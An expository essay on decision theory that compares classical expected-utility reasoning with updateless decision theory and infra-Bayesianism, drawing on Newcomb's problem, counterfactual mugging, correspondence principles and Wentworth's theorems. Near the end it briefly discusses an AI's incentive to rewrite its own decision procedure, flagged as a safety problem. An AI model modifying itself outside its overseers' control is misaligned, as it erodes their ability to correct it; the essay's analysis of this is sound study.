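# When a new theory of agency is meant to contradict the classical one: recovery, departure and error

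## The classical verdicts and the two theories that reject them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In the classical theory, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, calculated from a single probability distribution that it revises by conditioning on what it observes.

People who propose a new mathematical theory of agents often check whether it reproduces the classical results as special cases. This check is awkward for updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesianism, because their creators wanted some of the results to differ. In updateless decision theory, an agent picks the complete plan that looks best before it has observed anything, then follows that plan whatever it observes. Infra-Bayesianism, which developed out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on learning and AI alignment, gives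 the agent a set of probability distributions instead of one and ranks plans by their worst case over the set.

### Expected utility, conditioning and policies

Someone about to take a long walk must decide whether to carry an umbrella. In the version of this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 0.6. Walking dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. In general, the expected utility of an act A is

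EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A.

The verdict depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the three outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The problems below have payoffs in dollars, and the usual calculations treat every dollar as worth the same utility. This is a simplification, but the payoffs are so unequal that it matters little.

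A prior is the assignment of probabilities that an agent holds before some piece of evidence arrives. Conditioning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets it out, has two main steps: the agent drops the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, and then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to one. Suppose the walker can listen to a forecast, and starts with these probabilities:

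| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Forecast of dry weather | 0.1 | 0.3 |

After a forecast of dry weather, the walker sets the top row to zero and divides the bottom row by 0.4. The probability of rain is now 0.25 and leaving the umbrella is worth 7.5, so the walker should leave it. After a forecast of rain, leaving it is worth only about 1.7, so the walker should take it.

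The walker could instead choose a policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation, before hearing the forecast. Two forecasts and two acts give four policies. Following the forecast is worth 6 on average, always taking the umbrella 5, always leaving it 4, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests 3. These values are ex ante, calculated before the walker hears the forecast, while the values of 7.5 and 1.7 are ex post, calculated afterwards. Choosing a policy in advance and choosing an act after the forecast lead to the same behaviour here, because the outcome on a day with a dry forecast depends on the weather and what the walker does that day, not on what the walker would have done on hearing the other forecast. In an environment where the outcome also depends on what the walker would have done, the best policy can prescribe a different act from the one that is best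 after the observation.

### Newcomb's problem

One dispute concerns the meaning of P_A(o), the probability of an outcome "on the supposition" that the agent acts a certain way. The test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

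| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the million given that the agent takes one box. If the prediction matches the agent's act 90% of the time, whichever act it is, then taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. The evidential verdict is therefore to take one box.

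In causal decision theory, an act's value depends only on what the act brings about. The predictor has already finished, so the agent can no longer affect the probability x that the million is there. Taking one box is worth x × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of x, so the causal verdict is to take both.

The two theories agree whenever the agent's acts are probabilistically independent of the states of the world, as they are in most everyday choices. Some exceptions are realistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists medical cases, in which a condition and a behaviour share a cause, and the Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike. In the dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but each player's choice is strong evidence about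 the other's.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a person who takes one box could still have had another $1,000 by taking both. They can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, if there is time to do so before the predictor acts, and still hold that the act is a mistake. Both camps maximise expected utility with a single prior and condition on what they learn, so their disagreement is within the classical theory.

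### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes a case in which both camps give the same answer and updateless decision theory gives the opposite one. Omega, an honest and accurate predictor, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. Because the coin landed tails, Omega asks for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

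| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value ex ante | Value ex post, on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, heads and tails each have a probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A policy of refusing is worth $0, since Omega neither takes nor gives any money. Once the agent conditions on tails, the probability of heads is zero, so the $10,000 no longer contributes to the expected value. Paying is then worth −$100, compared with $0 for refusing.

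Nesov designed the problem to exclude the easy justifications for paying. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed a binding contract beforehand. Omega will never come back, so a reputation for paying is worthless. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so that nobody can justify paying by appealing to parallel worlds in which the coin came up heads and a copy of the agent collected the reward.

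Under these conditions a causal decision theorist refuses to pay, because paying causes nothing good. An evidential decision theorist who takes one box in Newcomb's problem also refuses, because once tails is certain, paying is no longer evidence of anything the agent wants. The updateless agent pays because the policy of paying has the higher expected value before the coin is tossed. LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* records general agreement that an agent able to commit itself in advance should do so. People disagree only about whether an agent who made no commitment should pay when asked.

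In the umbrella case, the walker's result under one forecast did not depend on the plan for the other. Here the payment on heads depends directly on what the agent would do on tails, because Omega predicts it. The problem is also harsher than Newcomb's. A one-boxer usually gets a million dollars, whereas an agent who pays Omega loses $100, and any benefit would have come only if the coin had landed heads. The claim that payers end up richer is therefore true on average over the toss but false of every payer whom Omega actually asks.

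Some authors swap the roles of heads and tails, so readers of the literature should check which is which. In the blog post *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018), God asks for $5 on heads and pays $1,000,000 on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of $499,997.50 before the toss. The comment thread *Why is it a 50⁄50 chance?* includes another reversed version, in which the request is for $101 on heads and the reward is only $100 on tails. A policy of paying there loses 50 cents on average, so an updateless agent would refuse, like everyone else.

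### When the truth is in the prior

Infra-Bayesianism starts from a different objection, which concerns the prior. A learning agent's prior spreads probability over a set of hypotheses about its environment. The prior is realizable if it gives the true environment positive probability, however small, which game theorists call a "grain of truth". Otherwise, the prior is nonrealizable, or misspecified.

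For realizable priors the classical theory has a strong guarantee, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized it as the claim that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree once they have enough data in common. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact statement with a proof. Let P be the agent's probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and Q the true one. Suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q (that is, Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P). Then, with probability one under Q, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give, after n observations, to any event in the whole remaining future tends to zero as n grows.

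A grain of truth is enough to meet the condition. If the agent gives the true hypothesis a weight w greater than zero, then P = wQ + (1 − w)R, where R is the mixture of all the other hypotheses. The probability of any event under P is then at least w times its probability under Q, so any event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P.

The convergence follows from how the data change the weights on the hypotheses. After n observations, the weight on the true hypothesis equals w multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under Q to its probability under P. As part of its proof, QuantEcon notes that this ratio converges, with probability one under Q, to a limit above zero, so the weight on the true hypothesis does not fall to zero. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) explains that, roughly, each competing hypothesis either comes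 to make the same predictions as the true one or loses its weight. The agent's forecasts will therefore be right, though it may never learn which of several hypotheses is true if they end up making the same forecasts.

The result does not require a simple or stable environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that it needs no assumption that the future resembles the past. They also describe securing a grain of truth for any rich class of hypotheses as challenging, and they devote much of the paper to doing so for agents that must predict one another.

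However, an agent can forecast well and still decide badly, because it gets data only about the course of action it follows. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the agent learns the value of its own actions but not of the actions it never takes. It can therefore predict its own future correctly forever without trying a better policy.

### When it is not

A coin example shows how differently a Bayesian agent's predictions can turn out when its prior lacks a grain of truth. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, describes an agent who assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the agent assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip.

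If the coin has a fixed bias, this estimate converges to it. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate converges to one half, which is the correct long-run frequency, although the agent misses a perfectly predictable pattern. A third coin produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. After seven flips the estimate for heads is 6/9, and eight tails follow. After fifteen flips it is 6/17, and sixteen heads follow. More data does not help, because at the end of each run the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the face that won't appear in the next run, and it takes longer to correct itself every time.

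A prior spread evenly over all possible biases of the fixed-bias coin gives any exact bias, say 0.65, probability zero. The prior is therefore technically nonrealizable, and QuantEcon notes that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this case. The estimate still converges, by a different theorem. Nonrealizability therefore removes one guarantee, and the outcome depends on how the truth differs from the hypotheses. Infra-Bayesians think the bad cases matter because the real world is too complex for any agent to include an exact description of it among its hypotheses.

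Updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesianism depart from the classical theory in different ways. In counterfactual mugging, the classical verdict is to keep the $100, and updateless decision theory contradicts it. Under a nonrealizable prior, the classical agent can still compute an act with the highest expected utility, but the theorem that gave it reason to trust its forecasts no longer applies, and infra-Bayesianism offers another way to choose. Both theories would fail a check that counted every difference from the classical answers as an error, whatever their reasons for differing. This raises the question of whether agreement with those answers can still test a theory built to change them.

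## The view that a new theory must recover the old results

One answer is that it can, because a new theory owes an account of whatever the old one got right, however much else it changes. People who take this view usually argue from physics. Special relativity contradicts Newtonian mechanics about space, time and mass, yet the two theories give almost the same numbers for anything much slower than light. In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². In relativity, its kinetic energy is

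½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + smaller terms),

where c is the speed of light. At one hundredth of the speed of light, the correction is less than one part in ten thousand. At half the speed of light, it comes to about 24%. A physicist can therefore work out where the old formula is good enough, how wrong it is elsewhere, and why nobody noticed the error sooner.

### The correspondence principle

Physicists call the demand for this kind of agreement the correspondence principle and credit it to Niels Bohr. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle*, Bohr meant something narrower. In his early theory of the atom, an electron gives off light when it jumps from one permitted orbit to another, and Bohr linked these jumps to the frequencies present in the electron's classical motion. Scholars still dispute which link he had in mind. The general version comes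 from textbooks such as Max Born's of 1933, where Born wrote that quantum mechanics must agree with classical mechanics for large masses and large orbits. When the physicist Léon Rosenfeld suggested to Bohr that this was his principle, Bohr protested that such agreement was not a principle but "an obvious requirement for the theory".

The philosopher Heinz Post turned the requirement into a rule for all of science in 1971. Under his General Correspondence Principle, an acceptable new theory must "degenerate" into its predecessor under the conditions in which tests have confirmed the predecessor well. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, writes the rule as an equation:

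S* = T(L | Q).

Here S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory, L is the new theory, Q is a condition that restricts L to the old theory's domain, and T is a translation between the two vocabularies. For kinetic energy, Q is the condition that v is much smaller than c, and T pairs the relativistic terms with the Newtonian ones.

Post surveyed three centuries of physics and chemistry and thought the record supported his rule that a new theory must recover the old results. One of his favourite examples was the periodic table, which chemists kept unchanged when quantum mechanics replaced the earlier theory behind it. He also meant the rule as a standard, and said that theories which fail it belong in the "wastepaper basket". The only counterexample he found was quantum mechanics itself, which he believed nobody could reduce to classical mechanics, but he considered this a flaw in quantum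 mechanics and kept the rule.

Few physicists would take as strong a position as he does, but the reasoning behind the rule is strong. The experiments that agreed with Newton are still evidence after someone proposes a new theory, and a theory that contradicts their results is wrong about them. The rule also gives researchers a way to test a new theory early, when it usually has few experiments of its own. Its predecessor may have thousands, and researchers can check the new theory against all of them without running any again. A mathematical theory of agents may have no experiments behind it at all, so comparing it with the classical results can be almost the only early check.

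### What theories lose when they change

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued that scientific revolutions destroy some explanations while they supply others. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do by saying that all metals contained phlogiston and the ores did not. The chemists who replaced phlogiston with oxygen gave up that explanation and for a long time had no other. Philosophers call such a loss a Kuhn-loss. Post's claim about the historical record is, in effect, that there are no Kuhn-losses in the well-confirmed part of a theory.

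Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, attacked the broader claim that earlier theories are "limiting cases" of later ones. One of his examples is Ptolemy's astronomy, which used a device called the equant to let a planet's main circle turn at a varying speed. Copernicus abolished the equant, so Ptolemy's system is not a special case of his. Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, replied on Post's behalf that the important part survived. Ptolemy and Copernicus both built up a planet's motion by adding circles to circles, and mathematicians still do much the same in Fourier analysis, where they represent a repeating motion as a sum of simple ones. Saunders conceded that some theorem or explanation in an old theory will always lack an exact counterpart in the new one, but he thought only significant losses count. Hartmann raises the good objection that nothing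 could ever count against the thesis if the significant parts of a theory are whichever parts turn out to have counterparts.

The equation E = m₀c² for the energy of a body at rest raises a different problem. It is unchanged when relativity is restricted to low speeds, and nothing in Newtonian mechanics corresponds to it. So relativity does not turn into Newton's theory even where Newton's theory works, though the two predict the same measurements there. Radder (1991), in *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle*, concluded that correspondence between theories is mainly mathematical and empirical, seldom conceptual, and holds only for certain parts of the theories.

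Hartmann distinguishes seven kinds of correspondence, from shared terms to shared mathematical structure. Two theories may have one kind without another. Bohr's model of the atom and later quantum mechanics, for example, give approximately the same spectrum for hydrogen from very different assumptions. Hartmann finds Post's rule too strong, doubts that a weaker universal rule is easy to state, and recommends that scientists treat the various correspondences as tools to try when they seem to suit the problem. He also points out that it may be unclear whether the rule applies. When he wrote, some of the theories proposed for high-temperature superconductors did not reduce to the established theory of ordinary superconductors, and it was far from obvious that physicists should abandon them for that reason. A theory that covers only new phenomena may not have to recover much of the old theory.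 Updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesianism do not qualify for this exception, because their supporters offer them as general accounts of how an agent should choose.

The rule also needs a justification. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, reads it as an instruction to make the smallest revision of the old theory that removes its conflict with the data. Some philosophers defend this as part of what we call science. Shaffer answers that a convention is not evidence, and that scientists have often broken this one. Others say that information is valuable, so we should give up as little of it as possible. But when concepts change as much as they did between Newton and Einstein, often only an equation survives, and Shaffer argues that an equation without an interpretation has no confirmation to preserve. He allows that the rule may be right, but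 says nobody has given an adequate reason for it.

These objections count against requiring a new theory to keep the old theory's laws, concepts or explanations. They are compatible with a weaker principle, that a new theory must not contradict the observations its predecessor correctly predicted, and that its supporters should eventually be able to explain why the predecessor did so well. Even Laudan grants, in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, that scientists everywhere expect a good theory to explain its rivals' success. Karen Crowther, who studied the search for a quantum theory of gravity, argues that a relation weaker than reduction can serve most of the purposes for which scientists want reduction.

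### Egan's law and Wentworth's theorem

Writers on AI alignment know the requirement as Egan's law, from the line "It all adds up to normality" in Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine*. According to LessWrong's *Egan's Law*, a good explanation adds to our understanding without changing what we already know to be true. But it is hard to say what belongs to "normality". One commenter on the post *Adding up to normality* complained that the law is trivial if normality includes only statements about how things appear. For example, a stick half in water looks bent whichever theory of optics is correct.

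John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the law should be a theorem. His interest is partly practical. An AI system might predict the world better than we do while using concepts we do not recognize, and we would like some assurance that the things we care about still have a counterpart in its model. *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework* (Wentworth, 2020) proves such a theorem for one simple class of models.

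Imagine two analysts who study the same data. Each knows the long-run averages of certain features of the data, such as the average number of green widgets that a company sells in a day. Each then adopts the distribution with the highest entropy (roughly, the most spread-out one) that has the right averages, so as to assume nothing beyond them. If f(x) stands for the features of an outcome x, and μ for their averages, this distribution has the form

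P(x) = exp(λ · (f(x) − μ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λ · (f(x) − μ)).

The sum runs over all outcomes, and the analyst picks the weights λ that make Z as small as possible.

Wentworth scores a model by the average log probability it gives the actual data. The log of P(x) is λ · (f(x) − μ) − ln Z. Because μ is the true average of f(x), the first term averages to zero, and the score is −ln Z. A smaller Z therefore means a better model.

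Suppose the second analyst's model, the new model, is the better of the two. A third model combines both sets of features. Its Z is the minimum over two sets of weights, λ₁ for the old features and λ₂ for the new ones. The new model's Z is the minimum with λ₁ held at zero. A minimum over more options can't be higher, so the combined model is at least as good as the new one. If it is strictly better, the new model was missing something that the old one contained. If the two are equally good and the minimum is unique, then λ₁ must be zero and the two models are identical, so the new model already had the old averages right.

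Suppose there are four kinds of day: rainy or dry, and windy or calm. The old model contains only the fact that 60% of days are rainy, and its Z is 3.92. The new model contains only the fact that 80% are windy, and its Z is 3.30, so it predicts better. But it wrongly gives rain a probability of one half. A model with both facts has a Z of 3.23 and predicts better than either. If exactly half of all days were rainy, the new model would already imply this, and adding the fact would change nothing.

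Wentworth admits that, without the mathematics, the idea seems close to trivial. The proof also assumes that the analysts know the averages with certainty, as they might after collecting an enormous amount of data. Two models can make the same predictions now but different ones later. For example, a standard normal curve has a fourth moment of 3 whether or not the model explicitly requires it. If an analyst learns something surprising about the sixth moment, the fourth moment stays at 3 in the model with the explicit requirement but may change in the other.

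A month earlier, Wentworth (2020), in *A Correspondence Theorem*, went further into the structure of theories by proving when every possible account of the relation between two observed quantities must contain some common piece of information. This requires an exact constraint between the quantities, with any remaining variation in each independent of the other. For instance, if two separate sets of measurements always give the same gravitational constant, any later theory that reproduces the measurements must contain something that corresponds to that constant. The theorem does not apply directly to most statistical relations, which are looser than this, but Wentworth suggests that pooling many observations can often give an exact constraint.

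Both theorems are about models that predict data, and neither involves an agent that makes choices. A reader of the maximum-entropy post raised this point and asked whether practical advice also has to carry over to a new theory. Wentworth replied that it does to the extent that the old model predicted the world successfully. If a new model leads to different recommendations, the difference should be traceable to some case where the old model predicted worse than the new one.

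By Wentworth's standard, infra-Bayesianism's departures are better justified than those of updateless decision theory. The single-prior agent predicts the coin with doubling runs badly, whereas in counterfactual mugging neither the agent who pays nor the agent who refuses predicts badly. They agree on all the facts and differ only about what to do. A supporter of updateless decision theory can answer that this standard compares models of the world and takes the rule for choosing as given, when that rule is what is in dispute. That seems right, but it also means that Egan's law in its predictive form gives little reason for or against paying Omega.

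The same reader proposed a looser test, which does apply to advice. New theories nearly always change some recommendations, so a modest change is acceptable. But a theory that leads to something as abnormal as paralysis or fanaticism is probably wrong. Paying $100 to an honest predictor is strange, but it is neither paralysis nor fanaticism.

### Theorems, verdicts and successes

The classical results that a new theory might be expected to recover include theorems, verdicts about what to do, and practical successes. The new theory should treat these quite differently from one another.

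A theorem follows from its assumptions, so a new theory can never refute it, only show that the assumptions fail somewhere. The coin with doubling runs does not contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because the theorem does not cover that coin. One can test a more general theory by restoring the classical assumptions within it and checking whether the classical theorem follows. If it doesn't, either the terms of the two theories have been matched wrongly or there is a mistake in the mathematics. This is the strictest form of the test and the least controversial, because no philosophical argument about rationality can justify that failure.

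A verdict combines a theorem with a rule about what to do with it. Updateless theorists accept the classical arithmetic for counterfactual mugging but reject the rule that an agent should choose whichever act has the higher expected utility after conditioning. The rule is a claim about rationality that nobody has derived from the arithmetic, so it could be wrong, and the verdict could then be wrong even though the calculation is correct. Requiring a new theory to reproduce the verdict therefore assumes the rule that the theory's supporters dispute. The requirement may still be reasonable if there are independent grounds for trusting the verdict. LessWrong's entry on Egan's law extends the law to ethics on similar grounds, though only in a weaker form. According to the entry, ethical debate ought to end by explaining why we shouldn't eat babies, and a theory that recommended eating them would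 be discredited.

Walkers who follow a reliable forecast end up drier, or less encumbered, than walkers who ignore it. A new theory has to be compatible with practical successes like this, and its supporters have to explain them, but they need not use the classical explanation. They might show that the new theory gives the same advice in these conditions, or that the old advice worked for a reason its users had not understood. Copernicus, for example, had to account for the planetary positions that Ptolemy had predicted well, but he didn't have to keep Ptolemy's equant.

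The weaker principle that survives the historical objections applies fully to the old theory's successes. The old theorems must still hold wherever their assumptions do, because they have been proved. Neither the principle nor proof requires a new theory to keep a particular verdict of the old one, unless someone can show that the verdict is responsible for a success.

### What stands in for measurement

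In physics, the successes a new theory had to recover were measurements. Astronomers had recorded where the planets were, and these records did not depend on whether Newton or Einstein was right. It is hard to name anything that plays the same role for a theory of rational choice.

People's judgements about particular cases cannot settle whether a new theory of agency is right, because they conflict over the cases that matter, such as Newcomb's problem. Records of what people choose cannot settle it either. Psychologists and economists have documented many choices that violate expected-utility theory, but its defenders reasonably reply that it is a theory of how people should choose.

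Payoffs are a better candidate. Once we have fixed the utilities, we can add up two walkers' results over a year, and the one who heeds the forecast should finish ahead of the one who always takes the umbrella. This is a real measurement, and any theory that advised the walker to ignore the forecast would fail it. But it comes from a case where the classical and updateless theories agree. Measurements of slow bodies could not have shown whether Newton or Einstein was right about fast ones, and similarly, a long record of good results in ordinary choices doesn't show what to do when Omega asks for money.

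Physicists tested relativity against Newtonian mechanics by measuring fast bodies. Someone could likewise program a simple version of Omega. Over 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, an agent that always pays would collect $5,000,000 and hand over $50,000, while an agent that always refuses would end with nothing. But if we count only the 500 tosses on which Omega asks for money, the payer has lost $50,000 and the refuser has lost nothing. Both sides could predict these totals without running the program. They disagree about which total measures the quality of the choice, and running the program cannot settle that. The analogy with physics therefore holds for ordinary choices but fails where the updateless theory departs from the classical one.

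The view that a new theory must recover the old results holds up better for infra-Bayesianism. We can check against observations whether an agent's forecasts converge to the truth, so the classical theory's record as a method of prediction includes measured failures as well as successes. People may still disagree about how an agent should act once it knows that its forecasts are unreliable, and measurements help less with that question.

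### Recapture in logic

Logic may be a closer parallel than physics, since nobody established the laws of logic by measurement. Most logicians who reject certain classical laws still accept that they must explain why classical reasoning works so well in ordinary subjects. They call this classical recapture.

Graham Priest, for example, believes that some contradictions are true. His main evidence is paradoxes such as the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so Priest needs a weaker logic. In *The Logic of Paradox* (1979), he proposed one where a sentence can be true, false, or both.

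On Priest's view, some familiar inferences fail, including the one from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". Let A be the liar sentence, which Priest takes to be both true and false, and let B be a plain falsehood, such as "The moon is made of cheese". Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and "not A" is true because A is also false, but the conclusion, B, is only false. Yet people use this inference all the time, for example when they conclude that the keys must be in the coat because they are not in the bag. If the inference is invalid, its long record of success needs an explanation.

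Priest's explanation is that contradictions are rare outside the paradoxes. When every sentence in an argument is either true or false and none is both, his logic agrees with the classical one, so the inference about the keys is safe. In 1991 he added a formal version, in which the reasoner considers only the interpretations of the premises with as few contradictions as possible. For ordinary propositional arguments with consistent premises, this version gives exactly the classical conclusions.

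Jc Beall, who also accepts true contradictions, instead keeps the weak logic as it is and adds an escape clause to the conclusion. From "A or B" and "not A", a reasoner may infer "B, or else A is both true and false". Beall proved that every classically valid propositional argument becomes valid in the weak logic once its conclusion includes such a clause for each basic sentence in the premises. Logic alone does not rule out the escape clause, but the person looking for the keys does, because nobody seriously thinks that the keys both are and are not in the bag.

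Neither of them tries to recover the classical verdict on the liar sentence, because they set out to reject it. They recover the old theory's successes and state the condition under which its theorems apply again. A theory of agency could meet the same obligation by agreeing with the classical theory in everyday choices, where nothing depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, or where the agent's prior includes the truth. The agent would then have to judge whether its situation is everyday, much as Beall's reasoner has to judge whether a claim about the keys could be paradoxical.

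Recapture answers the complaint that a new logic would wreck ordinary reasoning, but it doesn't support the claim that some contradictions are true. Priest has to rely on the paradoxes for that. Similarly, a supporter of updateless decision theory who has shown that it gives sensible advice about everyday decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella, still needs an argument for paying Omega.

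## The updateless case for paying in counterfactual mugging

Supporters of updateless decision theory argue from the classical theory itself. Before the toss, a classical agent would bind itself to pay Omega, but once the coin has landed tails, it refuses. So the classical theory ranks paying above refusing as a policy but below it as an act. Anyone who wants a new theory to reproduce "the" classical verdict has to choose between these rankings, and the dispute is over which to choose. Updateless theorists keep the ranking of policies and deny that their theory can be tested against the agent's later refusal.

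### From Nesov's problem to functional decision theory

Writers on LessWrong liked to say that rational agents should win. Nesov ended *Counterfactual Mugging* by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, already had an unpublished theory that looked like a natural candidate to answer the question. Yudkowsky (2010) later described it in *Timeless Decision Theory* as an extension of the causal approach in which the agent represents itself as a computation whose output may be correlated with that of other computations, such as the one a predictor runs to forecast the agent's choice. A timeless agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

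But a timeless agent still conditions on its observations before it chooses. Once Omega reports tails, the heads branch has probability zero, so no correlation with it can matter. In July 2009, as the LessWrong wiki's *Counterfactual Mugging* notes, Yudkowsky put the case on a list of problems he couldn't solve. He was sure the answer should be "yes", because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them, but he admitted he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know how the coin had landed, but had no good formal way to express that.

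A few weeks later, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gave a procedure that does this. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August and notes that the name "updateless decision theory" came later. Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating, and claimed only to have put it in a more understandable form.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published functional decision theory, which Dai regards as a variant of his own theory. A functional agent picks the output of its decision procedure that has the best results, counting everything that depends on the output, including other people's predictions of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says the intuition behind it is that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. In one case he discusses, a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes,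 an agent who can see the million still gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yet almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational even when the agent can see the million.

### How the procedure works

Dai wrote his procedure for an AI that knows its own source code, S. The AI receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and has to return an output Y.

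1. The AI starts with a list of programs that might describe the world, each with a prior weight. Some of these programs run S, or run something that gives the same output as S, such as a predictor's model of it.
2. For each possible Y, the AI works out how every program on the list would run if S returned Y on input X.
3. It calculates the expected utility of each Y, using the original weights.
4. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

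The AI never deletes the programs that X rules out. It uses X only to identify which runs of S its present choice controls.

Dai's first version chose the output for each input separately, which turned out to be a bug, and in 2010 he changed it so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

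The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, before it looks at any input. When it then receives the input X, it returns f*(X).

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging swaps heads and tails but reaches the same result as Nesov's calculation. The policy of paying beats refusing by the usual $4,950 on average, so the AI hands over the money when Omega asks for it. Omega does not have to be very accurate. If it predicts correctly with the same probability q for either policy, paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%.

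Dai also checked that his procedure recovers ordinary conditioning where it should. In his example, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right colour. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, just as a classical agent would. The AI's prediction after two red balls affects its score only if the first two balls are red, so the other cases cancel out when it compares possible predictions, even though it never rules them out. In counterfactual mugging the heads branch doesn't cancel out, because Omega's payment there depends on what the agent would do on tails.

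### Why an agent would choose to pay

Suppose a programmer has to write an agent's code before Omega tosses the coin, and wants the agent to make as much money as possible. Code that pays earns more on average, so the programmer writes that. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* turns this into a general rule. The agent should imagine that its creator had unlimited time to fill in a table with the best output for every input, and should return the entry for the input it has just received. Another reader jokingly called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The name fits because the agent's choice depends on what its creator knew, and a programmer who already knew that the coin had landed tails would write code that refuses.

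The same argument applies to people. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines Omega telling someone that it would have given them $10,000, but it simulated asking them for $100 and they refused. Anyone told this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Before the coin toss, this encounter is as likely as being asked for the $100, so everyone has a reason to want to be that sort of person, which requires paying when asked.

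Updateless theorists also object to the way an updateful agent changes its mind. A walker who plans to take an umbrella if rain is forecast still wants to take it when the forecast comes. In counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent that learns the coin landed tails abandons the plan it would have made before the toss, although that plan already specified what to do in that case.

An agent like this has a reason to rewrite itself. If it learned today that Omega would toss a coin tomorrow, it would calculate by classical methods that it should turn itself into an agent that pays. One commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, concluded that studying theories an AI would soon discard is a waste of time. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* treats this as a safety problem, because an AI with an incentive to modify itself may do so in dangerous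 ways. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketches some basic results for expected-utility maximizers that follow several versions of updateless decision theory. Such stability counts in a theory's favour, but it can't be enough, since an agent with a foolish rule might also see no reason to change it.

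The rewriting argument applies only to an agent that has not yet learned how the coin landed. An updateful agent that has just heard "tails" gains nothing by rewriting itself, so the argument shows that it should have become a payer earlier, but not whether it should pay now.

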